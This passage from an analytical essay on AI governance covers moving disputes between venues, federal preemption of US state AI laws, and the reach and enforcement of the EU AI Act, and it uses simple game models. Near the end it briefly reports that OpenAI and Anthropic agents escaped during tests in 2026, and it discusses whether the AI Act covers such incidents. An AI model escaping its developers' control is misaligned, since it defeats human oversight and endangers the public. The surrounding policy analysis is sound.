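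The ceiling is stricter than the state laws as written but weaker on average. It is stronger on average than state laws alone only if the chance of federal enforcement is above six sevenths (about 86 per cent). That chance matters for the FRONTIER Act because the secretary of commerce, who would decide whether to suspend a model, answers to the president. A president who opposes slowing AI down might appoint someone reluctant to use the power.

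Supporters of a national rule can reply that state enforcement is uncertain too. State governments face pressure from companies and Washington, as the defeat of Utah's bill suggests. If there were a 30 per cent chance that states would not enforce their laws either, state laws alone would have an expected stringency of 4.2, and the ceiling would be better. Opponents of a ceiling would answer that a developer is unlikely to escape enforcement in several states at once.

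The FRONTIER Act is a partial compromise. State attorneys general who opted in would receive developers' safety reports and could sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. If the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the states' cases would have to wait. States could thus enforce the national rules when the federal government did not, and developers would still have only one set of rules. But state attorneys general could not order a developer to suspend a model, and state legislatures could not add new duties in the three preempted areas if the federal rules became outdated.

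## Moving a dispute to another venue

Congress must pass a statute to preempt state law and move a decision from the state legislatures to itself. Parties who expect to lose in one venue have other ways to move a dispute, and sometimes they gain just by threatening to move it.

### Four ways to move a dispute

Forum shopping means choosing the existing venue expected to give the best result. The political scientist Marc Busch (2007) studied it in trade disputes that a country could take either to the World Trade Organization (WTO) or to a regional body. In the 1990s the United States went to the WTO to challenge Canada's protection of its magazines, because the North American trade agreement largely exempted cultural industries. Busch argues that the choice also depends on precedent, because a country wants a ruling it can use against others later rather than one they can use against it.

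Regime shifting means moving rule-making on an issue to another institution in order to change the rules over time. It differs from forum shopping, which seeks a good decision under existing rules. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer (2004) used the term to describe the response to a 1994 agreement that obliged WTO members to protect patents. Developing countries and campaigners took up the issue in bodies concerned with health, biodiversity and human rights, where they had more support. They then used the principles developed there to press for changes at the WTO.

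Parties can also create a new venue if no existing one can do what they want. They can choose its members and voting rules, but they need the consent of whoever must fund or obey it, so creating one is usually slow.

A party can also widen the conflict by bringing in new participants. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight that onlookers may join, and argued that the losing side has the most to gain from involving them. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones (1993) linked this idea to the choice of venue, which they called venue shopping. In their account of American nuclear power, a few officials, committee members and companies made policy in the 1950s. Opponents later got the public to think about accidents instead of cheap energy, and courts, state regulators and other congressional committees became involved. Widening a conflict does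 not always change who makes the formal decision. When Utah's House set aside an AI safety bill in 2026, bereaved parents wrote to the governor and legislative leaders, but the same legislators still controlled the bill.

Moving a dispute can change whose law governs it and whose court applies that law, a distinction Issacharoff and Sharkey draw in *Backdoor Federalization*. xAI challenged Colorado's AI Act in federal court under the US Constitution. IAPP reports that in October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts under state laws on deceptive trade practices, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. So even if Congress preempts state AI statutes, developers may still face state judges applying general consumer law.

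### When a move pays

A move helps only if three conditions hold. The new venue must have jurisdiction over the dispute, its decision must prevail over the old venue's, and its pivotal members (those whose votes decide the result) must be friendlier. Let o be the outcome in the old venue and n the outcome in the new one. If q is the chance that the new venue both takes the dispute and prevails, and c is the cost of moving, then a move pays when

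q(n − o) > c.

Suppose a safety group would get a rule of stringency 2 from Congress and 7 from a state legislature. The group estimates an 80 per cent chance that the state has jurisdiction over a developer based elsewhere, and a 50 per cent chance that the state law then survives a challenge. The probability q that the state rule binds the developer is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the group expects to gain 0.4 × (7 − 2) = 2 points of stringency by moving. It should move if that gain is worth more to it than what it would spend on the campaign.

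Delay reduces the gain from changing venue. If the move takes a year and developers release many models in the meantime, the group might value the extra stringency 30 per cent less. The expected gain then falls to 1.4, so a campaign costing 1.5 is no longer worthwhile.

A party that moves a dispute can also lose allies, because people who agree on a rule may disagree about who should make it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, wants developers to publish safety plans. Yet Broadband Breakfast lists him among the legislators who opposed the federal draft of June 2026, which would have required such plans but also preempted state laws.

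Busch's point about precedent also applies to domestic disputes. If courts accepted that the FTC could displace state AI laws on its own authority, a later commission with different politics could use that power against state laws that developers like.

Opponents can also take a dispute to another venue. In 1998 President Clinton issued an executive order listing nine conditions under which federal agencies could displace state authority. Gilman, in *Presidents, Preemption, and the States*, recounts that the National Governors Association voted to oppose the order, Congress held hearings, and several members introduced bills to restore the earlier policy. Clinton suspended the order, consulted the states for more than a year, and issued a new order that gave them more protection.

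In the example, suppose that if the state law survives, developers ask Congress for a ceiling at 1 and have an even chance of getting it. The state law is then worth an average of 4 to the group instead of 7, and the expected gain from moving falls from 2 to 0.8. If the ceiling passes, the group gets a weaker rule than if it had stayed in Congress.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text with its 1,224 signatures and stresses that the signatories wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown,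 not to begin one.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so employees who signed it were not defying management. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it too, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Most employees did not sign. A count on the day of publication found 546 signatories at Anthropic, about 10 per cent of its staff as estimated from LinkedIn, and 350 at OpenAI, about 3 per cent.

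The pause game shows what the signatories could gain from moving the decision. With t = 5, a developer does better by continuing, whether or not its rival pauses. A government could change that by fining any developer that continues. With a fine of 1.5, a developer whose rival pauses gets 4 by pausing and 3.5 by continuing, so a joint pause becomes stable, although each developer still has to trust the other to pause. With a fine of 2.5, a developer does better by pausing even if its rival continues. No company can impose such a fine on its competitors. A US fine would not reach developers in China, which helps explain why the signatories wanted an international effort.

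However, no existing body has the power to set a common pace, so the signatories were asking governments to create a venue. In the meantime, their request committed the companies to nothing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, criticised the letter for "softpedaling" the risk that AI destroys civilisation. Zvi also wishes it had been blunter, but thinks the vagueness let people with different views of the risk sign. Widening a conflict often weakens the demand, because more people have to be able to support it.

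Five weeks later, five state legislators, the lead sponsors of the frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California, tried to move the same question in the other direction. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they called on developers to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work, with independent verification. They wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and that they did not intend the framework to replace legislation. But their statement does not protect developers from antitrust law, one of the main obstacles to such an agreement.

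Other officials wanted to add a venue without giving up their own. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for safety testing, incident reports and international coordination on the pace of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). They also asked Congress not to preempt state laws.

### Threats without clear legal power

A party may gain by threatening to move a dispute even if it lacks the power to do so. Suppose the federal government threatens to withhold a grant worth 10 to a state unless the state drops an AI law that its legislators value at 3. The legislators should give way if they see more than a 30 per cent chance that the government can and will carry out the threat. If they value the law at 6, they should give way only above 60 per cent. So a threat that would probably fail in court can still succeed if legislators place a low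 value on the law.

The government then has a reason to avoid a ruling. If it loses one case, legislators in every other state will take the threat less seriously. But they may also stop believing a threat that the government never carries out.

#### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, after Congress had twice failed to block state AI laws. The text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), includes these instructions:

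- The attorney general must set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. States with listed laws would lose federal broadband money meant for purposes other than building networks.
- Agencies must consider making other grants conditional on states not passing such laws, or promising not to enforce them while they receive the money.
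- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal reporting standard that would displace conflicting state ones.

An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge, like any other litigant. Agencies need authority from Congress to attach conditions to grants, and the order cuts off broadband money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It also directs the president's advisers to draft a bill that would preempt state laws, which would be unnecessary if the order could preempt them on its own.

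The funding threat depended on the Commerce Department's list, which was due on March 11, 2026. The department had not published it when the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado on April 24, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). Until the list was published, a state could not know whether its law would put its funding at risk.

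ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that in November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over the staff and open cases of the earlier task force. The new task force can still coordinate lawsuits against states, but it has many other duties. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its purposes as coordinating enforcement, protecting American AI from misuse and supporting innovation.

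It is hard to name a frontier safety law that the order alone stopped. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order, and Illinois passed a similar law the following year. The order may still have discouraged legislators from introducing bills, but that effect would be much harder to observe.

#### The FTC's proposed statement

The order also told the FTC to explain, within 90 days, when its ban on deceptive practices displaces state AI laws. The commission published a proposal in July 2026, almost four months late. The FTC (2026) says a company that distorts its model's answers for undisclosed ideological ends may be deceiving consumers. It says a state law that forces companies to do this conflicts with federal law and is "impliedly preempted". The threat is that a company could cite this theory when it challenges or disobeys a state law.

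Courts do not have to accept an agency's policy statement. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) argues that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place. States Newsroom reports that Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant who commented on the proposal, sees it mainly as political pressure.

So far the proposal has changed little. The FTC's main example of a preempted law was Colorado's AI Act, which the state had already replaced in May. The theory also barely applies to most frontier safety rules, since laws such as SB 53 require developers to publish plans and report incidents, not to make their models give false answers. Someone might try to use the theory to challenge a state rule requiring models to refuse dangerous requests, but it is hard to argue that a refusal is deceptive when the developer discloses it.

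#### Utah's HB 286

In a one-sentence memo dated February 12, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), White House officials called Fiefia's bill on safety and child-protection plans "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. They gave no legal argument and named no penalty. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they had already spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill without suggesting changes that would make it acceptable.

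The memo had no legal force, the Commerce Department's list did not yet exist, and Trump's order had told his advisers not to propose preempting state child-safety laws. The House majority leader still moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill died in the Senate, but Utah reporters agree that it stalled in the House.

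We can't tell from the timing what stopped the Utah bill. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that the bill had been stuck since early February, before the memo. But the White House was already lobbying Fiefia by early February, so that lobbying may have caused the early delay too.

Utah's Republican leaders also had their own objections to HB 286. They worried that laws on how companies develop AI could drive developers abroad, and the House speaker, Mike Schultz, saw a national-security problem in the bill, according to *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (Cabrera, 2026). Schultz did support a separate bill on companion chatbots, which the memo did not mention. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* reports that the chatbot bill passed the House 68–1 but fell three votes short in the Senate. HB 286 might therefore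 have failed in the Senate even if the House had passed it.

The White House probably helped keep HB 286 from a House vote. If so, it did so through its influence over fellow Republicans, not through any power to move the decision to Washington.

#### Colorado's rewrite

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as mortgage lending and hiring. It was the only state law that Trump's order named, though it was not a frontier safety law. Colorado replaced it before it took effect.

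| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 9 | xAI sues to stop the act |
| April 24 | The Justice Department moves to join the suit |
| April 27 | A federal magistrate judge blocks the state from enforcing the act |
| May 14 | Governor Jared Polis signs a replacement |
| June 30 | The old act would have taken effect |

This threat had more legal force than the others. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, partly because the act exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity. The argument did not rely on preemption, and a court that agreed could have struck down the provisions at once, without action by Congress. Colorado's attorney general had meanwhile said he would not enforce the old act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler, and no court had decided whether it was constitutional.

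The new law eliminates developers' duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops the bias audits and the diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged. But Polis had urged legislators for two years to revise the act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* attributes the new text to several years of negotiation, during which many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid Colorado. The approaching start date also gave legislators a deadline.

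The suits therefore cannot explain why Colorado wanted a weaker law. They may explain why legislators finally agreed on one in May or removed the diversity provision. We would know more if legislators had kept that provision and waited for a ruling.

The rewrite may also have helped the Justice Department by leaving its theory untested. The privacy group EPIC notes that some or all of the claims may now be moot. If so, the department can make the same argument against another state without having lost in Colorado. In August it backed xAI in a second case, a challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

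#### Connecticut's SB 5

In November 2025, when a draft of Trump's order targeting state AI laws became public, Connecticut State Senator James Maroney promised to introduce AI legislation anyway (Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Opposes Trump’s Draft Order Targeting State AI Laws* (2025)). Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026) reports that his bill, SB 5, passed the House 131–17 and the Senate 32–4. Both majorities were larger than the two thirds needed to override a veto. The Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, but he signed it on May 27, 2026.

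Connecticut's SB 5 has 39 sections on subjects such as companion chatbots, hiring software and social media, but it requires little of frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* explains that the law protects employees who report catastrophic risks and makes large developers set up an anonymous reporting process. Unlike California and New York, Connecticut does not require these developers to publish safety frameworks or report incidents.

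Federal threats may have contributed to this caution, but Lamont is a more likely cause. In 2025, before the order, a broader AI bill failed after he threatened to veto it, fearing it would hamper innovation. A state official with veto power can weaken a law more reliably than a president, who has no vote in the state.

### Do venues only reflect power?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that venues affect outcomes:

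1. A strong party can usually choose the venue, create a new one or ignore a decision it dislikes.
2. It will choose the venue that gives it what its strength would have won anyway.
3. The outcome therefore depends on the parties' strength, and the venue makes no difference of its own.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued similarly in 1994 that international institutions reflect the distribution of power among states and have little independent effect. Gilman's history of preemption gives the sceptic some support. She finds that presidents from Reagan to Obama defended state authority when it suited their policies and otherwise disregarded it. George W. Bush, for example, said that Washington should not impose its will on the states, but his agencies regularly preempted state law.

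Gilman's evidence that presidents choose venues to suit their goals doesn't show that the choice has no effect. If the venue made no difference, presidents would have no reason to care which level of government decided.

If the sceptic is right, the same parties should get similar results in different venues as long as their relative strength stays the same. Anthropic's two cases against the government come closest to testing this. The company won most of its claims in California and lost in Washington a month later, although the dispute was the same and the two sides' relative strength can hardly have changed. The statute each court applied and how far it deferred to the secretary of war are part of what makes a venue, so the cases are good evidence that venues matter.

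Even if the judges' differing politics explain the result, it still depended on which judges had the power to decide, and neither side could just pick the judges it wanted.

The administration's failure to preempt state laws is also hard for the sceptic to explain. Trump's party controlled both chambers of Congress in 2025 and 2026, and a statute was the most reliable way to displace those laws. An administration that could choose its venue freely would have chosen Congress. Despite its great power in the executive branch, the administration could not get the votes, so it had to rely on an executive order, a proposed policy statement, lawsuits and a one-sentence memo.

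The differences between Utah, Colorado and Connecticut are weaker evidence. In each state, a few people with power over the bill seem to have decided the outcome: House leaders in Utah and the governors in the other two. But the states differed in party, in the kind of law they were considering and in the pressure they faced. The White House may have sent a memo to Utah because it expected Republicans there to listen, and sent none to states where it expected a memo to have no effect. Comparing the three therefore can't separate the effect of the venue from that of the president's influence.

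The sceptic is partly right, because moving a dispute takes money, lawyers and allies, so powerful parties can try more venues. xAI could afford to sue Colorado and had the Justice Department's support, while the parents who wrote to Utah's leaders could do little more than ask them to reconsider. Weaker parties can still gain from a move, as opponents of nuclear power did, but they usually need a venue that is cheap to enter or a public ready to join them.

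A court ruling against the funding conditions in Trump's order would provide a better test. If the ruling barred agencies from withholding grants over state AI laws, it would remove a threat without making any state richer or changing who governed it. If legislatures that had shelved frontier bills because of the threat then passed them, the sceptic would have trouble explaining why. If they still did not pass them, the threat had probably mattered less than local politics or the president's influence over his party.

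## Rules that reach beyond the jurisdiction that makes them

A government can influence developers in other countries without changing where decisions are made, because it controls who may sell to its own people. The EU's AI Act covers every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so a Californian developer can avoid the act's duties only by staying out of that market.

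People often call this the Brussels effect, but they use the term loosely. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* separates four meanings, only one of which is direct legal reach. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) studies two ways EU rules spread beyond the EU. In the de facto effect, companies also sell EU-compliant products outside the EU, as Apple did when it switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. In the de jure effect, other jurisdictions pass similar rules. The political scientist David Vogel had earlier described a "California effect", named after the state whose strict car-emission standards spread to other states.

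### Five conditions, tested on frontier models

Siegmann and Anderljung, writing before the AI Act passed, identified five conditions that make a de facto effect more likely.

For a jurisdiction's rules to spread abroad, its market must be large enough that companies would rather comply than leave. The EU's share of the world AI market is estimated at no less than 15 per cent, with two estimates at 20 and 22 per cent. The companies must also sell in several regions, as the leading frontier developers do. EU rules on chemicals spread abroad because chemical companies sell worldwide, but EU rules on metals did not, because most metal companies are regional.

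The regulator must be able to write workable rules and enforce them. The EU is weaker here. The unit that evaluates models in the Commission's AI Office has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Even so, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, says models have become so advanced that they are getting harder to evaluate (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

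A jurisdiction's rules can change what companies do abroad only if they are stricter than the rules there in at least one respect. California and New York have narrowed the gap with the EU for frontier developers since 2022, but the EU still demands more outside testing. Virkkunen says developers of very capable models must use external experts, which California does not require.

For a jurisdiction's rules to reach beyond its borders, customers there must find it hard to take their business elsewhere. Few people would leave France to get a better chatbot, but a multinational company could do some of its AI work from an office in New York. The EU AI Act limits this option by covering some systems abroad whose output people use in the EU.

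The last condition is that separate versions for different regions cost too much. Siegmann and Anderljung stress "early forking", in which a company changes a basic part of a system early in development and then has to maintain two versions. If a safety rule affects how a developer trains a model, complying only in Europe could mean training a second model. But a company can easily show labels on AI-generated pictures only to Europeans. Security for model weights is almost impossible to split by region, since a thief who steals the weights in Texas has the same model that Europeans use.

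Developers can easily release a model at different times in different jurisdictions, though. A developer can sell a model in the United States while it finishes the work needed for Europe, so Americans may use the model for months before they benefit from the discovery of any problems during that work.

The de facto effect should therefore be strongest for duties that concern the model itself, such as security and tests for dangerous capabilities, and weakest for labels and local features. This effect is hard to measure because several developers had published safety frameworks before the act applied to them.

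### Imitation by other legislatures

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four routes by which EU rules can enter other countries' laws. Legislators may copy a rule they admire, and the EU may promote it in international bodies or make it a condition of trade. Companies that already comply may also ask their own governments to impose the same duties on their rivals. This last route is common for US and Californian rules, but Siegmann and Anderljung know of only one EU example, a scheme for environmental management.

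Other countries have imitated the EU's data-protection law. Within about four years of it taking effect in 2018, six countries, including Japan and Argentina, had adopted similar rules. Imitation is harder to prove for AI, because legislatures may be responding to the same problem rather than copying each other.

California's frontier AI law was a more obvious model for New York's and Illinois's than EU rules were. Siegmann and Anderljung had suggested that EU-style rules might reach Congress after states adopted them and companies asked for a single federal law. Companies did ask for one, but the state laws they wanted it to replace drew at least as much on the developers' own safety frameworks as on EU rules.

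Other jurisdictions can copy a law without advancing its aims. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) argue that the AI Act could spread in a way that undermines the EU's effort to export its values.

### When a developer should leave

Developers can respond to a strict rule by threatening to withhold their products. The threat is credible if complying would cost more than the profit earned in that market. In Europe, for example, that profit is the developer's European revenue minus the costs it would avoid by leaving. Those costs don't include training a model for the rest of the world, because the developer would pay for that anyway. So even a company that loses money overall may have good reason to stay.

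If it stays, it can offer one version everywhere or a separate version for Europe. Let P be its European profit before compliance, F the cost of building a safety measure, E the cost of running it in Europe, W the cost of running it elsewhere (including lost sales), and D the cost of maintaining two versions. The developer should leave if

F + E + min(W, D) > P.

If it stays, it should use the measure everywhere when W is less than D.

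Suppose a developer earns 20 in the EU and 80 elsewhere, and maintaining two versions costs 4.

| Safety measure | Cost to build | Cost to run in the EU | Cost to run elsewhere | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff review of risky requests | 12 | 3 | 12 | Stay, with a separate version for the EU |
| Safer training | 12 | 0 | 0 | Stay, and use it everywhere |
| Much more expensive safer training | 25 | 0 | 0 | Leave the EU |
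| The same, already built for another market | 0 | 0 | 0 | Stay, and use it everywhere |

Staff review costs the developer 12 + 3 + 4 = 19, so the developer gains only 1 by staying in Europe, and people elsewhere get no extra protection. Safer training costs the same to build but nothing to extend to other markets, so everyone gets it. If building it costs 25, the EU cannot obtain it alone, because the European market is worth only 20 to the developer. But if a second market worth 20 requires the same measure, refusing would mean giving up 40 to save 25, so the developer builds it. Two jurisdictions with compatible rules can therefore obtain safety measures that neither could obtain alone.

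Leaving a market is a developer's outside option, so a threat to leave is credible only if the developer would do better by leaving than by complying. If the market is worth 20 to a developer and safer training would cost 12, the developer would keep 8 by staying, and its threat is not credible. However, regulators can't see its costs, so it can claim that compliance would cost 25, which would make leaving look like the better choice. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave.

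A threat to delay is easier to believe. Suppose complying by launch day would cost the developer 14, because engineers would have to rush, but complying six months later would cost only 3. Waiting also loses half a year's European profit, which is 10, so it costs 13 in total, slightly less than complying by launch day. That could change if rivals would win over the developer's customers in the meantime.

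Companies have delayed several AI products in Europe:

- Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, two months after most of the world, because the Irish privacy regulator had raised concerns.
- Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features because of the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest platforms. It brought them to European iPhones the following spring.
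- Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold a model that could process images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

CER's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) describes such decisions as increasingly common. They are good evidence that companies will make Europeans wait, but the disputes were mainly about privacy and competition, so we can infer less from them about whether a frontier developer would give up the European market to avoid a safety test.

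### A game of rules and evasion

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model the contest between a government and a company as a sequence of decisions:

1. The government decides whether to regulate.
2. If it does, the company complies or evades.
3. If the company evades, the regulator tolerates this or steps up enforcement, for example by extending the law to conduct abroad that has effects at home.
4. The company can then withdraw from the market.

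The game can end with no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal. The paper's examples of withdrawal include Google's departure from China over censorship.

Each side anticipates what the other will do. Suppose the developer that earns 20 in the EU would pay 12 to comply, leaving it with 8. A fine of 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover of 300 would be 9. If it evades and the regulator does nothing, it keeps 20. If the regulator acts, it must pay both the fine and the cost of complying, leaving it with −1. Evasion therefore has the higher expected payoff if the developer thinks the chance of enforcement is below about 57 per cent. If the maximum fine were three times as large, that threshold would fall to about 31 per cent. A regulator with few staff is less likely to act, so it needs heavier penalties to get the same compliance.

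Companies can also evade a rule through regulatory arbitrage, moving to wherever the law is weakest. This works best against rules that depend on where a company trains its models, and less well against the AI Act, because moving the headquarters doesn't change where the customers are. Companies can still look for a lenient enforcer within the EU. Lancieri and colleagues say technology firms have captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so blocked enforcement of EU data-protection law. The AI Act reduces that risk for general-purpose models by having the Commission enforce the rules.

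When many governments regulate, the model has four possible outcomes: separate national rules that companies can tolerate, harmonised rules, one powerful jurisdiction's rules applied everywhere, or markets so divided that each needs its own products. Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to insist on their own rules where strategic interests are greatest and to cooperate selectively elsewhere. They think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term, whereas Siegmann and Anderljung had thought it likely for parts of the act.

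The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because some duties spread across borders more easily than others. Governments may insist on separate rules for training data or computing infrastructure, while developers apply the same security measures everywhere. So far, the frontier AI rules of the EU, California and New York are similar enough that a company can follow all of them with a single model.

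### The AI Act after August 2, 2026

The EU moved first by passing the AI Act in 2024, but the Commission could not punish breaches of the rules on general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, which for a large developer can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. Such a restriction can cost a developer more than the fine if Europe provides a fifth of its profit.

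The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set went to about ten companies with the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The second set covered copyright and training data. Virkkunen said it went to about 20 companies, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the number above 30. The companies in the second set had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. This looks like the partial evasion in the model.

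The recipients of the AI Office's first requests for information included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding. Each must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and the office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

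Whether the act covers the summer's AI incidents is a harder question, because the OpenAI and Anthropic agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such testing outside the act. If they are right, the EU can regulate the model a company sells but not the dangerous experiments before the sale. The exemption should be harder to claim if the agents ran on a model already on sale in Europe. The Commission could also argue that a developer whose agents escape has inadequate security for its other models.

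On November 6 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said formal investigations were possible. The companies were cooperating and had already answered the first requests, but the Commission was still checking whether they had complied with the act.

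The EU has also postponed part of the act through a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. The duties for most "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, now start on December 2, 2027 instead of in August 2026. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028 instead of in August 2027. The package did not postpone enforcement for general-purpose models. From December 2, 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

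### American trade pressure

A company's home government can make enforcement more expensive for a foreign regulator. Suppose making a developer comply is worth 6 to the EU and enforcement costs 2, so the EU gains 4 by enforcing. If the United States would respond with tariffs that cost Europe 5, the EU should tolerate the breach. If retaliation is uncertain, the EU should give way only if it puts the chance above 80 per cent, because the expected loss from tariffs is then more than 4. This applies only if the tariffs depend on what the EU does, since tariffs that are coming anyway give it no reason to tolerate the breach.

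In July 2026, American lawmakers urged President Trump to investigate two EU laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). They wanted him to use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign trade practices. That month, the European Commission announced a €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). He also promised to investigate European trade practices (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

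There is little evidence that these threats changed AI safety duties. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule, days after Trump's warning, and American companies were among the first to receive questions. The Omnibus is a more plausible example of such a change, but the Commission proposed it in November 2025, well before the threats of July 2026. Earlier American criticism may have contributed to the proposal, as may European companies' requests for a delay and the late delivery of technical standards that companies need to comply with the high-risk rules. The threats might still lead the Commission to choose a smaller fine or a longer dialogue to avoid a trade dispute, but outsiders would have trouble distinguishing that from ordinary caution.

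In November the US trade representative proposed a 15 per cent tariff on EU goods. *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück* (Frankl, 2026) reports that the stated reason was excess industrial capacity, not digital rules, and that the rate matches the ceiling in a 2025 trade agreement. Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, said Trump was using tariffs to pressure trading partners into concessions, according to Cotidianul's *Uniunea Europeană respinge noile tarife vamale impuse de Trump*. Even if Lange is right, this tariff gives the EU little reason to weaken the AI Act, because nobody has offered to drop the tariff in return.

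A tariff aimed at digital rules would give the United States more leverage. Washington is preparing further investigations, including one into alleged discrimination against American technology companies, according to a Politico report summarised in Головне в Україні's *Що нам втрачати?*. Politico also reports that European governments have become less afraid of conflict since the Republicans lost the midterm elections, and that many are open to taxing large digital companies. The requests to Chinese developers may help the EU answer a charge of discrimination over AI. If the EU dropped an AI investigation soon after Washington withdrew a tariff threat, that would be stronger evidence of American influence.

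### Europe's case and its critics

The Commission's Virkkunen says the act gives innovators legal certainty while protecting the public interest. She also says competition is now so intense that companies may sell products they haven't tested enough. She expects countries that reject AI rules to return to them quickly, because without limits they risk very serious incidents. The accidents of 2026 make her prediction more plausible. They also led the AI Office to press OpenAI and Anthropic for more information.

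Some critics think the EU enforces too little. Before the Commission's new powers took effect, researchers and campaigners urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. In the game, developers that see no early enforcement lower their estimate of the chance of being caught, which supports her view.

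Others object to the act's influence abroad. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues that the EU uses access to its market to impose rules on people who had no part in making them, with little regard for local conditions. The objection is strongest against rules that reflect European choices about speech, privacy or acceptable uses of AI, and weaker against rules on catastrophic risk. An accident with a Californian company's model could harm people in Kenya, who have no more of a vote on how the company tests its models than they had on the AI Act.

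CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), which received support from Amazon, Microsoft and others, recommends that the EU develop a common approach with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan instead of trying to become a "digital empire". This would partly answer the complaint about consent, at least for the countries that joined. It could also increase the EU's leverage, since a developer that could leave one market might not be able to leave several. But the EU would have to give its partners a say in the rules, and some of them may want weaker ones.

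## Bargaining in international bodies

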